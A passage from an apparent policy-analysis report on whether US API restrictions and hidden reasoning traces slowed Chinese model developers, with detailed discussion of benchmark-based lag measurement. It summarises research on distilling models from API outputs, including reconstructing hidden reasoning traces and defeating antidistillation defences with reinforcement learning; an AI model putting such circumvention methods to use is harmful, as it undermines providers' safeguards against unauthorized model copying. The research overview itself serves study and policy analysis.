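If the restrictions lengthened the lag by two months and developers released models six months after collecting the training data, comparing models released in the year after enforcement with earlier ones would give an estimated increase of only one month. Half of the later models would use data collected before enforcement. Starting the year at the announcement of OpenAI's regional block, two weeks before enforcement, would lower the estimate to about 0.9 months. Starting it six months after enforcement would give the full two months. For these rules, the choice between the announcement and enforcement dates therefore affects the estimate much less than allowing for the delay between data collection and release.

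The announcement date is still useful for checking whether the lag was already growing before anyone knew of a rule. A notice period also lets developers collect as many answers as they can before the deadline. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of its regional block, and a developer that collected enough answers in that time could have delayed the effect beyond the deadline. Anthropic gave no notice of its ownership ban.

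The cleanest choice in principle is to wait for the first model trained wholly under the new rule, but developers seldom publish when they collected their data. A model trained entirely after a rule took effect may also still learn from answers bought and stored before it. The sample is very small too, perhaps one flagship model per developer. And if a restriction hurts a developer, it may postpone its next model, which leaves an analyst who waits for that model with nothing to measure in the cases where the effect was largest.

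Later dates also add more rival causes, including other access rules. OpenAI's verification requirement came into force on 16 April 2025 and Anthropic's ownership ban on 4 September, less than five months apart. If some developers take three months from collecting data to release and others take nine, the effects of the two rules will overlap, and no choice of date will separate them. An analyst could compare developers that relied on GPT with developers that relied on Claude, but would first have to know which model each developer relied on.

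The most defensible approach is to split at the date of enforcement, leave out models released in the following six months, and then check whether the result holds with a delay of three or nine months. Six months is an assumption, since the true delay probably varies a lot between developers. The table applies the six-month delay to the three rules that suit such a test. It also lists the identity checks and the suspension, to make clear that they are not further test dates.

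| Rule | Announced | In force | Start of "after" with a six-month delay | Newly excluded | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI regional block | About 25 June 2024 | 9 July 2024 | 9 January 2025 | Direct API calls from mainland China and Hong Kong | Azure, VPNs, overseas servers and subsidiaries |
| OpenAI organisation verification | Week of 7 April 2025 | 16 April 2025, with o3 | 16 October 2025 | Unverified customers: o3 and o4-mini in tiers 1–3, reasoning summaries in all tiers | Older models, and o3's answers for most of tiers 4–5 |
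| Anthropic ownership ban | 4 September 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 4 March 2026 | Foreign subsidiaries under Chinese control, including cloud customers | Companies outside Chinese control, and other US providers |
| Claude identity checks | No date published | Case by case | Unsuitable | Users who fail a check | Users whom Anthropic never asks |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 12–30 June 2026, with Fable 5 back on 1 July | Unsuitable | All customers, as Anthropic applied them | All other Claude models |

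## Dating the rules on how much reasoning the API shows

US providers now return only a summary of a model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working out an answer) or nothing, even to developers who get past every rule on who may buy access. These limits are harder to use in a before-and-after test than the rules on access, because OpenAI never showed the raw traces of the models it hosts, and Anthropic had shown Claude's for only about three months when it switched its new models to summaries.

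### What a student can learn from a trace

A student model learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For a text $y$ of $N$ tokens, the probability in the training formula given earlier breaks up into

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For each term, the student has to predict what comes next from the question and everything written so far. If the teacher returns only a number, there are one or two terms, and the student has to get from the question to the answer in a single step. There may be hundreds of terms if the teacher returns its working, and most of the steps are then short enough to learn.

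The table gives three invented responses to the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5.

| What the API returns | Text | What a student could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47 | The answer to this one question |
| Summary | I counted the multiples of each number and corrected for the overlap. The answer is 47. | The plan, if the student can already carry it out |
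| Full trace | 100 ÷ 3 is 33.3, so 33 multiples of 3. 100 ÷ 5 is 20, so 53 in total. But 15 is in both lists, so I have counted some numbers twice. 100 ÷ 15 is 6.7, so 6 of them. 53 − 6 = 47. Check with 1 to 15: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 makes 7, and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. | How to do each step, how to notice the double counting, and how to test a method on a smaller case |

The summary would be much more useful if it included the line 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. How much useful information a summary leaves out therefore depends on how it is written. It also depends on the student model, since one that can already count overlaps needs only the hint.

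Full traces aren't always good training data either. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a trace with missing steps, needless elaboration or unfamiliar phrasing can be poor training data even when its answer is right. Traces also contain a lot of self-talk. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that student models assign low probabilities to these phrases, so training focuses disproportionately on reproducing them, although they carry little reasoning.

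### What each provider changed, and when

| Models | What changed | What the API shows in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning models | No trace from o1 (September 2024); summaries from o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | A summary on request |
| Claude | Full trace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025); summaries from Claude 4 (May 2025) | On Claude 5 and later, nothing by default and a summary on request |
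| Gemini | Moved to summaries during 2025 | A summary on request, which may be empty |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Full trace from its release (January 2025) | Full trace |

OpenAI's API began to show more reasoning in April 2025, when OpenAI added summaries. The developer simonw (2025) noted the new setting on 16 April in *Reasoning summaries*. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Showing "Reasoning Texts" or "Think" or "Chain of Thoughts" to Users* said that summaries worked only with o3 and o4-mini, so customers using o1 still got none. OpenAI shows users the reasoning only in summarised form "for safety", according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

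OpenAI's current guide is more explicit about distillation. OpenAI still does not expose raw reasoning, and customers may have to verify their organisation to see summaries from its latest models. The API can also return reasoning in a form that customers cannot read, so that a later request can continue from it. OpenAI discards this material in certain cases, such as when a customer switches organisations, and calls doing so one of its "safeguards against distillation". It tightened the conditions with GPT-6.2.

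Anthropic is the clearest case of a provider reducing how much reasoning its API shows. When it released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense the longer traces. It said only about 5% of traces were long enough to need this. In migration notes quoted in Willison's *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, Anthropic said that summaries keep the benefits of extended thinking "while preventing misuse". Anthropic may have been including distillation in "misuse", but the sentence does not mention it.

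Even so, a distiller could go on collecting full traces from an older model after Claude 4 came out. Amazon's cloud service AWS also sells Claude, and AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists full thinking output for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and summaries for Claude 4. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, the first few lines of a Claude 4 summary are more detailed than the rest, and customers who want the whole trace can ask their account team. Asking an account team probably suits an established company better than someone running thousands of fake accounts.

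Anthropic leaves out the thinking text on Claude 5 and later models unless the customer asks for a summary. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* describes the same default for Mythos Preview. A distiller can change the setting in one line of code, so the new default is not a further restriction.

Google's summaries are similar. *Gemini thinking*, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its example, calls them "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". A newer Japanese version, *Gemini の思考*, uses Gemini 3.8 Flash as its example and warns developers to expect some thinking blocks to have an empty summary or no summary.

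DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's reasoning traces in full in January 2025. Anyone can download OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset that pairs problems in maths, science and programming with the traces and answers R1 produced. R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek evidently did not need the API to show o1's raw traces in order to catch up as far as it did.

OpenAI publishes the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". So US providers withhold the reasoning of their best models, but a student can still learn from the full traces of weaker ones.

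Of these dates, only the release of Claude 4 comes close to suiting a before-and-after test. With the six-month delay used for the access rules, the "after" period would start on 22 November 2025, about five weeks after the one for OpenAI's organisation verification, so the two effects would be hard to tell apart. There is no "before" period for OpenAI, because o1 was its first reasoning model. Hiding o1's trace may have kept Chinese models further behind than they would otherwise have been, but it didn't remove anything their developers had been using. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that outsiders have obtained the full hidden reasoning of some models, so the official settings overstate how much providers have withheld.

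### What students learn from summaries

Several experiments have measured how much worse a student model performs when it isn't trained on the full reasoning trace. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers. They had other models shorten the traces to between 9% and 21% of their original length, then trained students on the full traces, the short ones, or the answers alone.

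Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, used 10,000 problems and a closed teacher model, GPT-5.4 mini. They compared training students on the teacher's summaries and answers with training them on reconstructed traces, in which another model fills in plausible reasoning that fits what the teacher revealed. Javaheri and colleagues also tested reconstructed traces, on about 8,000 maths problems, but then trained each student further with reinforcement learning, as a serious developer would.

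| Study | Student | Teacher | Test | Full trace | Summary or short trace | Reconstructed trace | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griot and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B | Mixed, mostly multiple choice | 86.2% | 81.5–83.0% | – | 78.1% |
| Griot and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-397B | The same | 65.7% | 62.0–62.1% | – | 59.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-5.4 mini | MATH500 | – | 16.4% | 52.4% | – |
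| Javaheri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-14B-RL | Three maths tests, after reinforcement learning | 30.5% | About 24% | 26.7% | – |

Full traces gave the best accuracy in every configuration that Griot and colleagues tried. Their scores also allow a rough estimate of how much of a trace's value survives shortening:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{score with short traces} - \text{score with answers only}}{\text{score with full traces} - \text{score with answers only}}$$

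This is between 42% and 60% for Qwen3.5-9B, depending on which model shortened the traces, and about 45% for Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest student, Qwen3.5-0.8B, kept 80% or more. Cutting off the full trace at the same length usually produced a worse student, so a summary's content matters as well as its length. Short traces also made training two to nearly eight times faster, so a developer with little compute might choose them even if the full ones were available.

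A summary from an API may be worth less than that. Griot and colleagues told their models to preserve the essential logical steps, whereas a provider has no reason to make its summaries good training data. The summaries that Zhang and colleagues got from GPT-5.4 mini were fairly long, with a median of 592 tokens, though the reasoning was about 4.2 times as long. But the one they print for a problem on vectors mostly describes what the model is going to do and contains none of the calculation.

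The loss from training on answers alone, without any working, varies much more. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% on the school maths set GSM8K after training on full traces and 5.2% after training on answers alone. *The Distillation Game* found nearly the same contrast. Griot and colleagues' answer-only students did far better, probably because most of their tests were multiple choice, and a model can answer many such questions from what it already knows.

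The result from Zhang and colleagues looks like the strongest evidence that reconstruction works, since it more than triples the score. But part of the 36-point difference may arise because training on bare answers made Llama worse, lowering its score to 16.4%. Their other student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suggests this can happen to a capable model, since its MATH500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on a teacher's bare answers. Some of the benefit could also have come from DeepSeek-R1, because the reconstructing model had learned from R1's traces. Zhang and colleagues checked for this on another test, JEEBench, by replacing R1 with a much weaker model. Qwen reached 31.6% with reconstructed traces, against 19.7% with the weak model's own, so GPT-5.4 mini's output must have contributed something.

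Javaheri and colleagues conclude that reconstructed traces are about as good as full ones once the student has gone through reinforcement learning. On their two harder tests, the student scored 22.5% and 21.0% with reconstructed traces, and 23.6% and 19.4% with full ones. But on GSM8K it scored only 36.7% with reconstructed traces, compared with 48.7% with full traces and 40.7% with no distillation at all. A second round of training on harder problems nearly closed the gap, leaving averages of 31.0% and 32.3%. They found a similar pattern on hard maths with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Unexpanded summaries gave the student no lasting benefit.

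A rough reconstruction can be enough because reinforcement learning needs only one successful attempt at a problem to have something to learn from. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A student with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try has only a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If distillation raises the chance per try to 1%, that becomes 47%. The traces only have to help the student succeed occasionally, because reinforcement learning can then raise its success rate. Consistent with this, Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to increase the share of problems a student could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning usually did more to improve its accuracy on the first attempt.

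The same study suggests that some student models hardly need the traces. Full traces followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by about six or seven points for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2B, but by no more than 1.3 points for three small Qwen2.5 models. If the large models of Chinese developers behave like Qwen, hiding the traces would have set them back very little, but it would be rash to assume that they do. None of the students that went through both stages had more than three billion parameters, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that Qwen models respond unusually to reinforcement learning. The problems may also have been too easy for a better teacher to make much difference.

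### Spoiling the trace instead of hiding it

A provider could also show the reasoning but alter it so that students learn badly from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method. It uses a stand-in student to estimate which tokens would make a student worse, then raises the odds that the teacher chooses them at each step, by an amount the provider can set. The paper reports that, at the same teacher accuracy, students learned significantly less from these traces than from ordinary ones.

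Protecting reasoning traces against distillation can make them harder for ordinary users to read. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes traces that become ungrammatical, include nonsense tokens or get stuck in loops, and reports that a rival method, Defensive Output Generation, makes traces change topic abruptly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows a trace switching to another language after a question in English. The final answer can still be right in such cases, so a provider that checks only accuracy would miss the problem. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) found that strong protection often comes with a notable drop in correct answers as well.

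Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling still hinders a student model after reinforcement learning, using settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and by 30%. A Qwen2.5-0.5B student scored 34.9% and 30.7% on the altered traces, compared with 38.0% on normal ones. After reinforcement learning, all three versions scored about 41%. They treat the defence as broken. However, the same student reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, so the normal traces had barely helped it and the defence had almost no gain to prevent.

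Their second test is more informative because normal traces did improve Llama-3.2-3B's score, from 24.3% to 27.9%. With altered traces it scored 22.3% or lower, worse than with no teacher at all. The defence worked in this test, though Javaheri and colleagues suggest the student may simply have had a worse teacher.

Other researchers rewrite the trace after the teacher model has generated it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, training on rewritten traces cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, almost as low as training on answers alone. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* aims to keep the rewritten text useful to people, and reports that the information remained intact according to human judges and similarity measures. These results may overstate the protection against a determined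 distiller, since Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study that trained its student models with reinforcement learning before measuring the damage.

Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a provider to accept. This makes altered traces an unlikely cause of any lag so far.

### Which skills a summary protects

Summaries omit the least on easy problems. Javaheri and colleagues print GPT-5 mini's response to a question about the number of orders in which someone can eat seven pieces of fruit. Its summary goes through the whole calculation twice and is longer than the final answer. Claude's summary of the same problem is shorter but also includes the formula and all the numbers. A student would lose almost nothing by seeing these summaries instead of the full trace.

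Reasoning traces are much longer on hard problems, so shortening them can remove more. One of the teacher models that Griot and colleagues used wrote about 1,750 characters per problem on simple arithmetic and 18,700 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The science traces also shrank the most, to between 5% and 9% of their original length. Much of the removed text was probably repetition, but a model that shortens a trace also cuts dead ends and checks, which may be what a distiller wants most. Anthropic says the 5% of Claude traces it condenses are the long ones.

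Hiding the trace should therefore hurt a student most on hard problems with short answers, such as competition maths and advanced science. Even there, a developer can often check the answers automatically and use reinforcement learning to make up part of the loss. For translation or ordinary writing, the answer contains most of what a student would copy, so hiding the trace probably matters less. A provider that wants to protect a particular skill can refuse to answer questions that draw on it. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity queries defeated a rival's attempt to distil that skill.

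Agentic coding is harder to protect by hiding the trace. A model doing this work reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks test results, often over many steps. The provider can't hide these actions when the customer's own software has to carry them out. OpenAI also notes that its models can write visible text between stretches of reasoning. A student model can learn from the visible actions and text that the teacher ran the failing test first, searched for the function it named, changed two lines and ran the test again. The trace would add the reasons for looking at that function, or the other repairs the teacher rejected. This extra information is useful, but it is a much smaller share of the full record than in a maths problem where the API returns a single number.

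Javaheri and colleagues believe reconstruction would work about as well for agentic coding as for maths, but they tested only maths. They also point to reported campaigns that targeted agentic skills when only summaries and intermediate outputs were available, though the size of any gain is unknown. If the move to summaries did hurt Chinese models, it should have hurt them more in hard maths and science than in agentic coding.

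## Measuring the lag

Analysts measure a Chinese model's lag by matching it with a US model of about the same ability and counting the time between the two releases. They can do each step in more than one way. One analyst's estimates for Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, range from 1.2 to 11 months.

### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking lag is the time since the US frontier first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The forward-looking lag is the time Chinese developers take to match a particular US model.

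The forward-looking and backward-looking lags can differ a lot. On the scores that Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September 2026, the first Chinese model to beat OpenAI's o3 (16 April 2025) was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (27 January 2026), so the forward-looking lag for o3 was 9.4 months. But K2.5 scored between o3-pro and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 7.6 and 5.7 months earlier, so the backward-looking lag on the day K2.5 came out was between 5.7 and 7.6 months.

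A forward-looking lag is only a forecast until a Chinese model has matched the target, though it is still useful to people who have to prepare for a capability before it becomes widely available. The backward-looking lag is better for a before-and-after comparison because it can be observed, but it can miss a leap at the frontier. If a US company released a far stronger model tomorrow, the best Chinese model would still match the same older US model, and the backward-looking lag would be the same as today.

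### Brackets and trend lines

Two models almost never get exactly the same score, and new ones appear weeks or months apart, so an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the US frontier models that score just below and just above it. The lag is longer when measured from the release of the older US model and shorter when measured from that of the newer one. Interpolating between the two release dates gives a single figure.

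The alternative is to fit one line through the successive best US models and another through the successive best Chinese ones, then measure how far apart they are in time. If $U(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the heights of the US and Chinese lines on date $t$, and $u$ and $c$ are the points they gain per year, the lags in years are

$$L_{\text{backward}} = \frac{U(t) - C(t)}{u} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{forward}} = \frac{U(t) - C(t)}{c}$$

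Suppose the lines are 7 points apart, the US line rises by 14 points a year and the Chinese line by 10.5. The backward-looking lag is then six months and the forward-looking lag eight, because Chinese developers have to cover the same 7 points at a slower pace.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers trend lines. They don't depend on which US model happened to come out in which month, and they show whether the lag is growing. The same article concedes that the result depends on the shape of line the analyst chooses, and that a line can hide a sudden change.

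Trend lines hide sudden changes, which is a serious fault when the question is whether API restrictions worked. A restriction that abruptly slowed Chinese developers would cause such a change, but a line fitted to two years of releases would take several more releases to show it. Brackets respond immediately, though they also respond to flukes. It seems best to use brackets for the main comparison and trend lines to check that the result doesn't depend on one unusual model.

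Epoch AI uses a variant of the bracket. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and measures how long ago the leading US model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag it finds is 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model surpassed it in May 2024.

Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops all at once. Using the September scores, the lag would have been 7.1 months on 15 July 2026, 4.4 months the next day, when K3 came out, and 5.9 months by 1 September. Measuring only on release days therefore gives shorter lags than averaging over all days, and comparing the two kinds of figure would show a change in the lag that never happened.

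### How the ECI makes one score out of many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't support a comparison over several years, because early models score almost nothing on a hard test and later models all get nearly full marks on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI's documentation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which is adapted from item response theory, a technique for comparing students who have sat different exams. The index ranks Google's models, and Google DeepMind funded the work and two of its researchers are co-authors.

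The model predicts the score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 2, one with a slope of 1 and the other with a slope of 4. A model with capability 2 should score 50% on each. A model with capability 2.5 should score 62% on the first benchmark and 88% on the second. The steep benchmark separates similar models well but, as Epoch AI explains, models also run out of room on it sooner.

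A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Shifting every capability and difficulty by the same amount leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so many sets of numbers fit equally well and the researchers have to fix the scale. The paper gives an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses a different scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without an uncertainty interval, so these two models evidently anchor it.

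Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted their statistical model to these scores without filling in the missing ones. This works because shared benchmarks link the AI models. If a US model has scores on benchmarks A and B and a Chinese model has scores on B and C, their results on B connect them, and other models' scores on A or C help establish how hard those benchmarks are. They excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks because it would have too few links to other models.

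Missing scores can still bias the result. The fit corrects for how hard a model's tests were, but not for the model being unusually good at those particular tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. A Claude model with results only on coding tests would get too high a score, as would a Chinese model whose early results came mostly from its own developer's announcement. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model and say they chose one for simplicity.

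The paper's error bars show how far a model's estimated capability can move before the fit gets 5% worse. This tests how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it is not a confidence interval. The public index has 90% intervals, and Epoch AI describes re-estimating the index on 500 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of its data. These intervals reflect how much a score depends on which data Epoch happened to have, but not the possibility that a single number is the wrong way to summarize capability.

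The US frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days. The interval for a new model's score is normally five points wide, which amounts to more than four months of lag.

### Kimi K3 in full

Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for K3 when Moonshot announced the model. scaling01, an independent analyst, first estimated a score of 158.3 from K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index. When early benchmark results from Epoch came in, scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's own figures to calculate a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models.

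1. GPT-5.3 Codex, just below K3, came out on 5 February 2026, 161 days before it. GPT-5.4 Pro, just above, came out on 5 March, 133 days before.
2. With an average month of 30.44 days, that makes 5.3 and 4.4 months.
3. K3's preliminary score was much closer to that of GPT-5.3 Codex, so interpolation gives a figure near the top of the range, 5.27 months.

The trend lines for the two countries were 6.1 months apart.

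Epoch AI has since published its own score for K3, which is 157.3 in its data of 1 September 2026, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. This is nearly two points above the preliminary figure, but K3 is still between the same two models, which now have 156.2 and 158.6. The estimated lag is therefore still between 4.4 and 5.3 months. K3 is now near the middle of that range, and interpolation gives 4.9 months. Other scores at the top of the scale also rose, with Claude Fable 5 going from about 160 in scaling01's article to 162.5. Comparing Epoch's new score for K3 with the old scores for US models would therefore make the lag look shorter than it was.

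The bracket understates the uncertainty because it treats K3's score as exact. At the bottom of Epoch's interval for that score, K3 would fall between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, a lag of 7.1 to 7.9 months. At the top, it would fall between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, a lag of 2.8 to 4.4 months. The lag could therefore be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.9 months, even if the US scores are exact.

Epoch's rule treats models within one point of each other as equal, so a small difference in score can change the measured lag. The rule gives a lag of 4.4 months for K3 because GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.22 points higher. If K3 had scored 0.22 points more, the two would have counted as equal and the lag would have been 2.8 months.

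On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 49 days before K3 and Fable 5 37 days before, which puts K3's lag between 1.2 and 1.6 months. The trend lines on that index were 2.9 months apart.

scaling01 trusts this index less than the ECI as a measure of general ability, because tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and because the firm sets the weights by hand instead of estimating how hard each benchmark is. The objection is reasonable, though Epoch also has to choose which benchmarks to include. The Artificial Analysis index may be the better guide for a company that wants a model for everyday coding. It is a poor guide to whether Chinese developers have caught up in mathematics, where K3 was clearly weaker. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths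 problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

To estimate a forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave the model a score only on its own version of the ECI, and scaling01 converted that score to 161 on Epoch's scale, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The trend line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the launch. These dates assume that the trends continue and that the converted score is right. Epoch's scores for top models have risen since scaling01 made the calculation, so the target of 161 would also need recalculating.

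| Score | Method | Lag of K3 or of Chinese models, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary ECI, 155.5 | Bracket | 4.4–5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, 155.5 | Trend lines for both countries | 6.1 |
| Epoch's ECI, 157.3 | Bracket | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch's ECI, 157.3 | Bracket, allowing for the 90% interval | 2.8–7.9 |
| Epoch's ECI, 157.3 | Epoch's rule with a one-point tolerance | 4.4 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Bracket | 1.2–1.6 |
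| Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines for both countries | 2.9 |
| ECI of Mythos Preview, 161 | Forward-looking, all Chinese developers | 11.0 (8.7–14.4) |
| ECI of Mythos Preview, 161 | Forward-looking, Moonshot or Z.ai alone | 8.6 or 8.8 |

The backward-looking evidence on the ECI suggests that K3 lagged by about five months on its release day, though three or seven months is quite possible.

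### Why other yardsticks disagree

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out two months before V4. The choice of tests explains most of this difference. On three maths competitions, V4 scored between 96% and 97%, slightly above Opus 4.6 and within a few points of GPT-5.5, but nearly all models get those questions right. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't tune their models to it. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

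CAISI's method resembles Epoch's but works on individual tasks. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is $\sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$, where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty, with no slope parameter. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It runs the agentic tests with the same software and token budgets for every model, whereas many ECI scores come from outside sources with different set-ups.

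CAISI's estimate of eight months is for V4, while Epoch AI's estimate of about five is for a different model, K3. The two organisations nearly agree about V4, since Epoch's September scores give V4 Pro 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. They differ more on whether V4 represented the Chinese frontier. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Epoch scored Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, nearly two points higher. On Epoch's scale, the lag is 5.0 to 6.4 months for K2.6 and 8.5 to 10.4 for V4 Pro, so treating V4 as China's best model that week would have overstated the national lag by about three or four months.

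In some tests, the lag is shorter for cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall but similar to the newer Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the lag of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro at 4 to 7 months. It tested them on 70 tasks that each exercise a specific skill, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps.

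| Evaluator | Chinese model | Test | Comparable US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1, from the release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3, from the release dates |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
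| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber range | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |

The last row doesn't fit well within the headline range. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4 Pro and was not at the cyber frontier even then, so V4 Pro's lag on the cyber range was probably more than seven months. UK AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and adds that a model may stall there because it can't sustain a long plan rather than because it lacks cyber skills. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It compares open models with closed ones, which in this case means Chinese models with American ones.

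*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best US models. On a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. In another test, of 41 tasks, it never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading US models did so in 20 tasks on average. The assessment gives no lag in months, and its overall cyber score for K3 comes from a single benchmark, so any lag estimated from its trend chart would be unreliable.

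Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gave the smallest-sounding gap, 2.7%. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 by that much in March 2026, with a rating of 1,503. The ratings come from Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A lead of 2.7% is about 40 points. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of votes for the leader is

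$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-40/400}} \approx 0.56$$

People would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage gap between the ratings means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though no votes had changed. To convert the gap into months, an analyst would need to know when a US model first had a rating of about 1,463.

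Arena scores also reflect what people like in an answer, which may be its style or layout. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests, where models build web pages. By that measure, Chinese models had no lag in July 2026, although K3 trailed a seven-month-old model that month on FrontierMath, which tests mathematics instead.

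### Choosing an index before looking at the result

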